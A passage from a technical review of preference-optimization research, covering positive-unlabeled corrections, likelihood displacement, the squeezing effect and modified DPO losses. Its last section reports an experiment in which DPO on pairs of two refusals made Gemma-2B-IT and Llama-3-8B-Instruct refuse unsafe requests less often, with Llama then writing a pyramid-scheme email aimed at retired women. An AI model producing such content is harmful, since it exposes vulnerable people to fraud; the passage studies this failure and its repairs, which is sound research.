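KTO and BCO did worse on every task than training without negative examples, which is fairly direct evidence that labeling a mixed set of responses as bad can do harm. C-BPO outperformed all three, but the comparison with BCO doesn't isolate the effect of the PU correction, because C-BPO also computes its reference point differently. It keeps a separate running average for each set so that the larger set can't pull the reference point toward itself.

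In another experiment, Ma and colleagues measured the harm to shared material. They fine-tuned a model on a group of users with similar writing, then personalized it for one of them, using the others' text as the mixed pile. The probability of the others' text fell markedly under BCO but stayed higher and more stable under C-BPO. Because the users wrote similarly, much of what BCO suppressed was presumably writing that the target user would have accepted.

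A high α worked best when the mixed pile held the texts closest to the user's own, and a lower α worked best when it held the most distant ones. To estimate α before training, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's. They then divide its average output on the other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts by the user. If these averages are 0.4 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.5. For randomly drawn texts, the estimate came close to the best value found by trial.

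### Findings that a report leaves out

Radiology has a similar labeling problem. A report on a chest X-ray mentions what mattered to the doctor at the time, and may leave out a mildly enlarged heart if the X-ray was taken to check the position of a tube. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists review images from CheXpert, a public dataset, and compared the radiologists' findings with the original reports. They counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it was definitely or probably there.

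| Finding | Present but not mentioned | Unmentioned but present |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Partly collapsed lung | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

PU-DPO trains on pairs of reports that differ in one finding. A language model edits a draft report into two versions, one that mentions the finding and one that doesn't. If the doctor's original report mentions the finding, the version that includes it should be preferred. If not, standard DPO would treat the version without it as preferred, which is wrong whenever the doctor left out a finding that was present.

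Let m be the implicit reward of the version with the finding minus that of the version without it, and α the share of all X-rays that really show the finding. The loss is

α · E_known[−log σ(m)] + max(0, E_all[−log σ(−m)] − α · E_known[−log σ(−m)]),

where "known" means X-rays whose reports mention the finding. When the clipping is inactive, this simplifies to

E_all[−log σ(−m)] − α · E_known[m].

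Every X-ray pushes the model toward leaving the finding out, and the known positives push back with a constant strength of α. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a batch of 64 X-rays with 32 known positives and, at α = 0.6, about 6.4 hidden ones. If the model already prefers mentioning the finding by 90% on positives, the hidden positives push it the wrong way by 0.09 and the known ones push it the right way by 0.15. The net push toward mentioning the finding is 0.06, the same as with complete labels.

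Standard DPO, averaged over the same data, simplifies to the same formula, except that α is replaced by the share of X-rays whose reports mention the finding. PU-DPO therefore in effect gives the known positives extra weight to make up for the positives that the reports don't mention.

#### Gains with random and real omissions

To test this under controlled conditions, Kobayashi and colleagues took correctly labeled images, half of them positive, and randomly removed the finding from up to 30% of the positive reports. They compared PU-DPO with standard DPO and with Dr-DPO, a variant designed for noisy preferences in general. The table gives the share of real findings that the trained models reported.

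| Finding | DPO, complete labels | DPO, 30% removed | Dr-DPO, 30% removed | PU-DPO, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 75% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| Enlarged heart | 77% | 68% | 69% | 78% |

PU-DPO recovered the performance lost to the omissions, but it was given the true value of α, which the other methods don't use. It also raised more false alarms for enlarged hearts, correctly clearing 87% of the healthy cases compared with 91% for standard DPO.

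PU-DPO had a higher F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed findings and false alarms) than standard DPO in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons covered three models and three findings on the real reports in two datasets. Most gains were small, with a median of about 0.01. The largest was from 0.81 to 0.87, for LLaVA-Rad on collapsed lungs.

Kobayashi and colleagues used 500 images labeled by five radiologists to test the method on findings that the original reports had missed. PU-DPO found more of the missed collapsed lungs than standard DPO did, but no more of the missed enlarged hearts. The correction had worked for enlarged hearts when the omissions were random, but in real reports they were not. In a statistical test, images with an unreported enlarged heart differed from those with a reported one (p = 0.016), while the other two findings showed no such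 difference. This is to be expected if the method depends on the assumption that known positives are a random sample of all positives. However, the test set was small, with only 20 unreported cases of fluid around the lung, and Kobayashi and colleagues don't claim statistical certainty for the overall gains.

The PU-DPO paper gives conflicting advice on what to do when α is uncertain. It calls a low estimate the safe choice, though one that may give up some of the gains, based on a test that shifted α by 0.03 in each direction and used the images labeled by five radiologists. But it recommends erring slightly high after a separate experiment on fluid around the lung, in which the finding was removed from a random 20% of the positive reports and the true α was 0.5. In that experiment, PU-DPO with α set to 0.4 reported 69% of real findings, the same as standard DPO. Under the simplified formula,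 the two losses were nearly the same at that setting because 40% of the reports still mentioned the finding after the removals. With α set to 0.6, PU-DPO reported 81% of real findings, compared with 76% at the true value, and its F1 score was also higher. This suggests that α also controls how readily the model reports a finding, in which case the better direction to err depends on whether a missed finding or a false alarm is worse.

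PU-DPO corrects preference labels that name the wrong version in a pair as the winner. Robust DPO corrects labels flipped in either direction, while PU-DPO corrects flips in only one. PU-DPO doesn't need to account for whether the losing version is acceptable, because its pairs are built so that one version gets the finding wrong. The boiling-point pair is different because both answers are right.

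### When silence depends on the response

Chatbot users sometimes copy an answer they like, and developers can log this at no cost. An answer that nobody copied may still have been good. People are much more likely to copy useful code than a pleasant conversational reply, so the copied answers are not a random sample of the good ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, built a method for this case, ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model. It assumes that a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is also in a situation where they would act on it. This gives four groups:

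| | User would act | User would not act |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| User dislikes the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

One part of the model estimates the probability y that the user likes an answer, and another estimates the probability t that the user would act. ImplicitRM uses these estimates to compute how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each of the three remaining groups. If y is 0.8, an uncopied answer in a conversation where t is 0.3 has a 74% chance of being one the user liked. For a factual question where t is 0.9, the chance is 29%. Each uncopied answer then counts partly as a good example and partly as a bad one, in these proportions. Training alternates between updating the proportions and updating the two estimates.

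Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. These are hard to get right because the logs record only how often users copy an answer, which is y times t. An answer that 80% of users like and 30% would act on has the same copy rate as one that 30% like and 80% would act on. Copy rates alone can't distinguish the two, just as comparisons alone can't determine the base rate, so the method has to rely on how the network generalizes across answers.

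They tested it on feedback simulated by hiding labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied = bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Kiryo and colleagues' PU loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

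The standard PU correction gave most of the improvement on the first two datasets, even though users' actions weren't random. On PKU-SafeRLHF, modeling those actions added more than the standard correction had. Wang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7B Qwen model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the reward model that treated uncopied answers as bad.

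The advantage over that simple method was largest when users rarely acted. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked and about 0.10 when they copied 90%. The simulation assumed, as the method does, that users never copy an answer they dislike. Accidental clicks would violate this assumption, and Wang and colleagues leave them to future work. Preference pairs violate it more seriously, because one response wins even when both are bad.

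### A teacher's answer as the known positive

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use answers from a stronger teacher model as positives. For each prompt, the teacher writes one answer and the small model being trained writes several. The small model then scores its own answers, using the teacher's as a guide. Let r be an answer's score minus the score of the teacher's answer. Each answer gets a weight proportional to σ(γr) · exp(r/τ), where γ and τ are constants, and training moves the model's probabilities for the group of answers toward these weights.

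This method borrows the idea from PU learning that an unlabeled answer may be good, but it doesn't use a base rate or subtract anything. Two answers with the same score get the same weight, so the method doesn't treat one of two equally good answers as worse. But the weights in a group always add up to one, so a group of equally bad answers gets the same weights as a group of equally good ones.

One of the baselines applied DPO to pairs in which the teacher's answer was always chosen and the small model's always rejected, although some of the rejected answers must have been correct. On geometry problems, this lowered a 7B Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o from 61% to 46%, whereas Kou and colleagues' method raised it to 72%. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the whole gap can't be attributed to how they treat good answers.

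### Moving the correction to preference pairs

None of these experiments uses a mixed pile of responses that people rejected in a direct comparison. C-BPO's consists of other users' texts, PU-DPO's of X-rays, ImplicitRM's of single answers that users didn't copy, and Kou and colleagues' of the model's own samples. Their gains therefore don't show how a PU correction would affect good rejected responses in ordinary preference data. Putting preference pairs into C-BPO's formula, with chosen responses as the positives and rejected ones as the mixed pile, gives part of the answer.

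Some chosen responses are bad, but this matters little when most responses are good. At p = 0.8, 96% of the chosen responses and 64% of the rejected ones are acceptable. With α at 0.64, good responses would make up only 7% of what the corrected term treats as bad, down from 64%. Setting α to 0.64/0.96, or two thirds, would remove them entirely and give the formula derived earlier for isolating the bad responses. At p = 0.2, the correction targets the smaller source of error, since only 4% of the rejected responses are acceptable while 64% of the chosen ones are bad. C-BPO's first term still treats all of those bad chosen responses as good.

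C-BPO's method would give the same estimate of α whether the share of good responses, p, is 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose every response is clearly good or clearly bad, and annotators pick at random when both are good or both are bad. A classifier trained to distinguish chosen from rejected responses would then give chosen responses an average score of 0.58 and rejected ones 0.42 at either value of p. The estimate of α would be 0.72 in both cases, although the correct value is 0.67 when p is 0.8 and 0.11 when p is 0.2.

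The harder problem is that good responses that lose are usually worse than good responses that win. In the earlier model of responses ranked from 0 to 100, with those above 20 acceptable, a loss that treats every rejected response as bad puts the boundary between good and bad at rank 50. With unlimited data and no clipping, C-BPO's formula also puts it at 50, whatever the value of α. The formula gives the good and bad groups equal weight, so when the loss simply counts errors, subtracting the good responses multiplies the total by 1/(1 − α) and shifts it by a constant, which leaves the best classifier unchanged. PU-DPO's weights, with α at 0.64, would move the boundary only to 44. Clipping still lets the correction limit how hard training pushes, but the correction would not teach the model that a response at rank 30 is acceptable.

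This problem would be fixed if the positives were a random sample of the acceptable responses. A developer could get such a sample by drawing responses at random and having people judge each one on its own. Those judgments would also give the base rate of acceptable responses and a set of responses known to be bad, so the developer would no longer have to infer the bad ones by subtraction.

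## How pushing one response down changes the probability of others

A DPO update on the boiling-point pair gives equal weight to raising log π(A) and lowering log π(B). If every possible response had its own adjustable score, and its probability were proportional to the exponential of that score (a softmax), the gradient of log π(A) − log π(B) would be +1 for A's score, −1 for B's and 0 for every other score. A's probability would then always rise.

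Say A starts with a probability of 0.3, B with 0.5, and all other responses share 0.2. A step of size 1 takes A to 0.68, B to 0.15 and the others to 0.17. A has to gain, because the step multiplies its weight by e and the total weight by less than that. The other responses all change by the same factor, so none of them gains on another. Pan and colleagues derive an idealized solution for DPO with the same character,

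π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (share of y among chosen responses / share of y among rejected ones)^(1/β),

in which a response's weight depends only on its own wins and losses.

A language model computes the probability of every response from the same parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected response B also changes that of the preferred response A, along with those of answers nobody compared. The DPO loss allows A's probability to fall, provided that B's falls further. This drop in A's probability is called likelihood displacement, and whether it does harm depends on which responses gain the probability that A and B lose.

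### An example in two dimensions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from the text so far. Each token z has an output vector W_z, and its score is the dot product W_z · h. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model has only three tokens, with output vectors No (−1, 1), Never (−2, 0) and Yes (1, 0), and the hidden state h is (−1, 3). The scores are 4, 2 and −1, so "No" is the likely answer. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never", with the output vectors fixed, moves h in the direction No − Never, which is (1, 1), because log π(No) − log π(Never) equals (W_No − W_Never) · h. Each step of (1, 1) lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

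| Steps | Hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | (2, 6) | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| 5 | (4, 8) | 0.50 | 0.000003 | 0.50 |
| 6 | (5, 9) | 0.27 | 0.0000002 | 0.73 |

Training has widened the gap in log-probability between "No" and "Never" from 2 to 14, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". With β at 0.1, the margin is only 1.2, so DPO would still be pushing at 46% of its initial strength.

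The reversal comes from the first coordinate, which is positive for "Yes" and negative for "No" and "Never", so it roughly stands for agreement. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" and toward "No" means moving toward agreement. Subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, and the difference can point in almost any direction.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single pair of one-token responses, with the output vectors also free to change. At any moment in training, the log-probability of the chosen token y_w is pushed down more, the larger this sum is:

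W_w · W_l + Σ π(z) · W_z · (W_w − W_l),

where the sum runs over all tokens z other than the two in the pair. The first part measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how well the other tokens line up with the direction of training, and counts likely tokens more. A second theorem ranks the bystanders: those with the largest W_z · (W_w − W_l) gain the most.

In the example, "No" gains probability at first and starts to lose it only when "Yes" is more than twice as likely as "Never". *3D-Properties* (2024) describes the same sequence in DPO training, where the chosen responses first become more likely and then less likely, while responses outside the training pairs gain probability. A short run can therefore look healthy because it ends before the decline begins.

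### Training on one prompt

To test whether real models behave like this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that require the model to say in one token whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before training and after its largest drop.

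| Model | Trained to prefer | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |
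| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The chosen token lost probability in every run. When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the tokens that gained notably were variants of the chosen one, such as "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign. When the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability, a shift they call catastrophic.

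The size of the drop doesn't indicate whether a model will shift to a similar answer or to the opposite one. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but its answer was still a form of yes. Gemma-2B's probability of "No" fell by only a fifth of a point, yet the model shifted partly to the opposite answer.

Earlier work attributed displacement to the fine-tuning stage before DPO, conflicts between many training examples, or the length of the responses. With only one prompt and one-token responses, neither conflicts between examples nor response length can be the cause. Razin and colleagues also found similar results in models trained without the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO in place of DPO. These factors may still make displacement worse in ordinary training, but it happens without them.

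### A similarity score for longer responses

In a longer response, each token has its own hidden state, computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Pushing a token's score up or down at one hidden state changes the scores at another in proportion to the dot product of the two states. So if the rejected response has hidden states similar to those of the chosen one, pushing down its probability also lowers the probability of the chosen one.

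Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for a pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states that the model computes along the chosen response, and H_l the same sum along the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The first term estimates how much pushing down the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The second estimates how much pushing up the chosen response raises its own probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. The exact theorem has a separate coefficient, between −2 and 2, for each pair of positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to one. With this simplification, computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

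They tested the score on UltraFeedback by ranking all its pairs and taking five groups of 512, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. In every model, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose in the low-scoring groups and fell more as the scores got higher. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the dot product of their final hidden states, didn't predict displacement. When they ranked the pairs by these measures instead, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group. A second dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar results.

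Response length may explain part of this success. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where all hidden states are the same unit vector, a 10-token response A and a 30-token response B give a score of 10 × 30 − 10² = 200 when A is preferred and 30 × 10 − 30² = −600 when B is preferred. Razin and colleagues report that the rejected response is often the longer one in their high-scoring pairs. Dividing each sum of hidden states by its number of tokens removes this bias, and they use that version to filter safety data. The UltraFeedback test used the raw score, so it doesn't show how well similarity predicts displacement independently of length.

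The theory also covers only the direction of change at a given moment, and it treats the hidden states as free parameters instead of outputs of a network. It doesn't identify which full-length responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues have a formula for this too, but they say it is hard to use it to describe which kinds of text become more likely.

### Why pushing down an unlikely response feeds the likeliest one

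*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second mechanism, which comes from the downward push alone and doesn't require the two responses to be similar. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of token y reduces y's score by η(1 − π(y)) and raises the score of every other token i by η · π(i), so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

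The table shows one step of size 1 in two cases, with the rejected token unlikely in one and likely in the other.

| Token | Rejected token unlikely | Rejected token likely |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.90 → 0.957 | 0.50 → 0.72 |
| Bystander | 0.07 → 0.032 | 0.07 → 0.065 |
| Bystander | 0.02 → 0.009 | 0.02 → 0.018 |
| Rejected | 0.01 → 0.002 | 0.41 → 0.20 |

In the first case, the rejected token had almost no probability to lose, so most of what the top token gained came from the other two tokens, which lost more than half of their probability. In the second case, those two tokens lost about a tenth or less. Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability toward the top token the squeezing effect. They prove, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely other token always gains it. If one token dominates, all the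 others lose probability.

Their proof leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, as "No" and "Never" do, the two pushes cancel for every other token, leaving only +1 on the chosen token and −1 on the rejected one, as in a model with separate scores. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this. But two long answers soon diverge, and from then on each token of the rejected answer follows text that the chosen answer doesn't contain, so no upward push cancels the squeeze there.

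Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. All of these probabilities eventually fell. To find where the probability had gone, they followed the chosen response word by word and recorded the model's top prediction at each point. The total log-probability of these top predictions rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data).

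That rise shows the model became much more certain of its first guess, which may not be a good one. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why some models start repeating phrases after preference training, though their measurement doesn't test that directly.

### What later experiments support

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern with Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. DPO widened the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses by 14.5, but the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses fell by 27.6. The log-probability of the model's top predictions rose by 5.9. They also reproduced the effect in a simple classifier.

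Researchers have also found squeezing outside DPO. *SPS* (2026) reports it in reinforcement learning, where training also pushes down low-scoring answers, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because a downward push makes errors grow quickly there. For models that also process images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to the unchecked push against rejected responses that are already easy to tell from the preferred ones, rather than to preference training itself.

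A remedy based on the squeezing account has worked less well. Ren and Sutherland proposed fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts pushing them down. They point out that both are often reasonable answers anyway. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time. But when Mouiche and Bahi tried the remedy, it did not protect the chosen responses, which fell by 12.2, slightly more than under plain DPO. It did reduce the squeeze on unrelated responses, which fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

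The two theories also differ on which pairs are dangerous. For Razin and colleagues, they are pairs with similar responses, and for Ren and Sutherland, they are pairs whose rejected response the model would hardly ever write. Sampling both responses from the model being trained may therefore reduce one problem while adding to the other, because two samples from one model are both fairly likely but also tend to be alike. *3D-Properties* offers some support for Ren and Sutherland's theory with a toy model in which a rejected response that started at a probability of 0.12 took longer to collapse than one that started at 0.02. However, Razin and colleagues used the model's own samples in their refusal-training experiment, and the chosen responses still lost probability.

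### The case that displacement is usually harmless

Developers have trained many successful models with DPO even though it routinely lowers the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues take this success as a sign that this displacement is often benign in general instruction following.

Chosen responses can be expected to become less likely partly because of how training is set up. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference model. If that works perfectly, the chosen responses look like ordinary samples from the reference model. Averaged over such samples, log(π/π_ref) equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, so the average is never above zero. Any change to the policy therefore lowers their average log-probability. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses this argument to explain why likelihoods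 should decrease under DPO. In its experiments, the implicit rewards fell when fine-tuning came first and were positive when it didn't. But the paper warns that when likelihoods fall, DPO favors responses extrapolated beyond the data, which could cause overfitting.

The probability of one exact text is also a poor measure of whether a model can still give that answer. A drop of 11.9 in a response's log-probability makes it about 150,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, the same drop makes each token 11% less likely, and many rewordings of the same answer could gain the probability that the exact text lost.

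In practice, the drop is concentrated in a few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changed by less than 2.5, but the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. If the model has only switched to another word at that point, the answer may be as good as before. Im and colleagues give this concentration as the reason DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely.

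They also tried to prevent the displacement by penalizing any shift in the combined probability of the two responses (averaged over their length) away from its starting value. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose by more than 20% in relative terms, and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%. This suggests the displacement had done some harm, but their version of DPO also corrects for response length, which could account for part of the gain.

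In the harmless cases, many good responses are close to the chosen one. The boiling-point question, for example, has many correct answers. This is less true when the alternative to the chosen response is its opposite, as with "No" and "Yes".

### Losses that limit the damage

Several methods change the DPO loss to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them, including one it introduces, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tests were IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and the GSM8K math problems.

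| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Each model was trained once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The effects on probability are clearer than the effects on the scores.

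#### An added likelihood term

The simplest change is to add −α log π(y_w) to the loss, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, weighted by α. The push on the chosen response becomes βσ(−m) + α, while the push on the rejected one stays at βσ(−m).

With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term is 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the start of training, and its share grows as the DPO term weakens. When Cho and colleagues trained the small model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses did rise, but it approached 100% and the model moved far from the reference model. In their plots of the loss, α values of 0.1 or less did not fix DPO's problem, and a value of 10 caused extreme changes.

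The term does not protect a good rejected response. Probabilities add up to one, so a model that gives answer A nearly all the probability has almost none left for answer B. The term also teaches the model to imitate the chosen response even when that response is bad.

#### DPOP

DPOP (DPO-Positive) adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. Writing r for the implicit reward, the loss is

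−log σ(r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w)).

While the chosen response's probability is above its starting value, this loss is the same as DPO's. Below that value, the expression in brackets becomes (1 + λ)r_w − r_l, so a drop in r_w lowers it 1 + λ times as much as in DPO. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the method's inventors used values of λ from 5 to 500.

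In the 100-epoch run, DPOP made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and stayed close to the reference model. In a toy problem with four prompts, it kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but on one prompt the chosen response barely became more likely, and some responses outside the training pairs still gained probability. Cho and colleagues explain that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, so DPOP protects the chosen response without limiting how far the rejected one falls.

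*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also tested DPOP and the likelihood term on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B. Both did worse than the paper's own method, which changes how training handles difficult pairs.

#### Bounded DPO

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture,

π_mix(y_l) = λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l).

With λ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability. Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most β log 2 to the margin, or 0.07 if β is 0.1. Any further increase in the margin has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

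This gives the chosen response a guaranteed minimum. If the loss never rises above its starting value, then π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l) never falls below π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). Since π_mix(y_l) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), it follows that

π(y_w) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w).

Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response's probability can fall by at most half at λ = 0.5, whereas DPO sets no limit. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and the guarantee then fails for that pair.

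The mixture also weakens the push against the rejected response as that response becomes less likely. At λ = 0.5, the push starts at half of what DPO would apply at the same margin. It falls to 9% of DPO's push when the response has a tenth of its reference probability, and to 1% at a hundredth. Long responses pass these points quickly, since a hundredfold drop is less than 5 units of log-probability. After that, Bounded DPO trains almost entirely on the chosen response.

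Bounded DPO should spare a good rejected response much of the damage, but its optimal policy still gives that response zero probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the optimal policy gives the chosen response, A, a probability of 1. Under plain DPO, an optimal policy can also split its probability between A and a third good answer, as long as the rejected response, B, has none.

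Mouiche and Bahi similarly weaken the push on a rejected response as it becomes less likely. Their Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks as the model's average token probability on that response falls. In their Pythia-410M test, chosen responses gained 1.2 units with Gate-DPO but lost 11.9 with DPO, and unrelated responses lost 1.4 units rather than 27.6. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by only 8.5 units, compared with 14.5 under DPO. They argue that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean weaker learning, since much of DPO's gap came from a collapse in the rejected response's probability.

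#### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, start from the observation that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct. Their loss drops the reference model and adds three parts:

- The first is a likelihood term for the chosen response, with a weight of 0.1.
- The second is a penalty on very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response, softplus(−log π(t) − δ)^p for each token t, also with a weight of 0.1. Softplus is a smooth version of max(0, x).
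- The third pushes the two responses apart, but stops when the average log-probability per token is 1.5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

The second part of SLIME's loss pushes up the rejected response's probability, and none of the other three losses has such a term. With Afanasyev and Iov's settings (δ = 1.25, p = 2.5), a token with a probability of 1% gets about 54 times the upward push of a token at 50%. Once the gap reaches 1.5, no downward push remains, and the loss only pushes the two responses up.

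The SLIME experiments used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Gemma3-4B reached 6.15 with SLIME and 5.15 with DPO. Llama3.2-3B reached 5.49 and 4.92, and Qwen3-4B 5.93 and 5.30. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the differences were within or close to the margins of error, and DPO was ahead on Llama (11.1 to 9.7). Removing SLIME's term for the rejected response lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score to 5.74, and removing the term for the chosen response lowered it to 5.21. Keeping the chosen response probable seems to matter more, although protecting the rejected one also helps.

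These are benchmark scores, so they don't directly show that SLIME prevents displacement. The method also has seven settings to tune, while DPO has one. Its penalty protects rejected answers regardless of quality, so it would support the token probabilities of an answer that puts the boiling point at 50 °C just as it would those of answer B.

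## Pairs in which both responses are acceptable

Displacement does little harm when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. It can do more harm with refusals, because the main alternative to refusing a dangerous request is complying with it. Razin and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to make the chat models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often.

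One experiment used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and trained models on 85% of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a general reward model selected the chosen response, though selecting at random gave similar results. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In one such pair, the user asks for an email that draws retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses decline in one sentence and then offer, in identical words, to help with something else.

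Although no pair in the data ranked a compliant answer above a refusal, both models refused less often after one epoch of DPO. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar, and Llama now wrote the pyramid-scheme email.

The size of the drop may depend partly on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate they tried at which the loss still ended lower than it began, and more cautious settings might do less damage.

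### Three repairs

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar by the length-normalized CHES score. The second was to add a likelihood term for the chosen response. The third was to replace the models' own responses with human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models, so that a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. All three worked, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. The table shows how the log-probability of the chosen responses changed.

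| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on varied responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |

With filtering, the chosen refusals still became much less likely, but the models refused more often. Most of the probability those refusals lost must have gone to other refusals, so a developer has to look at what the model now writes.

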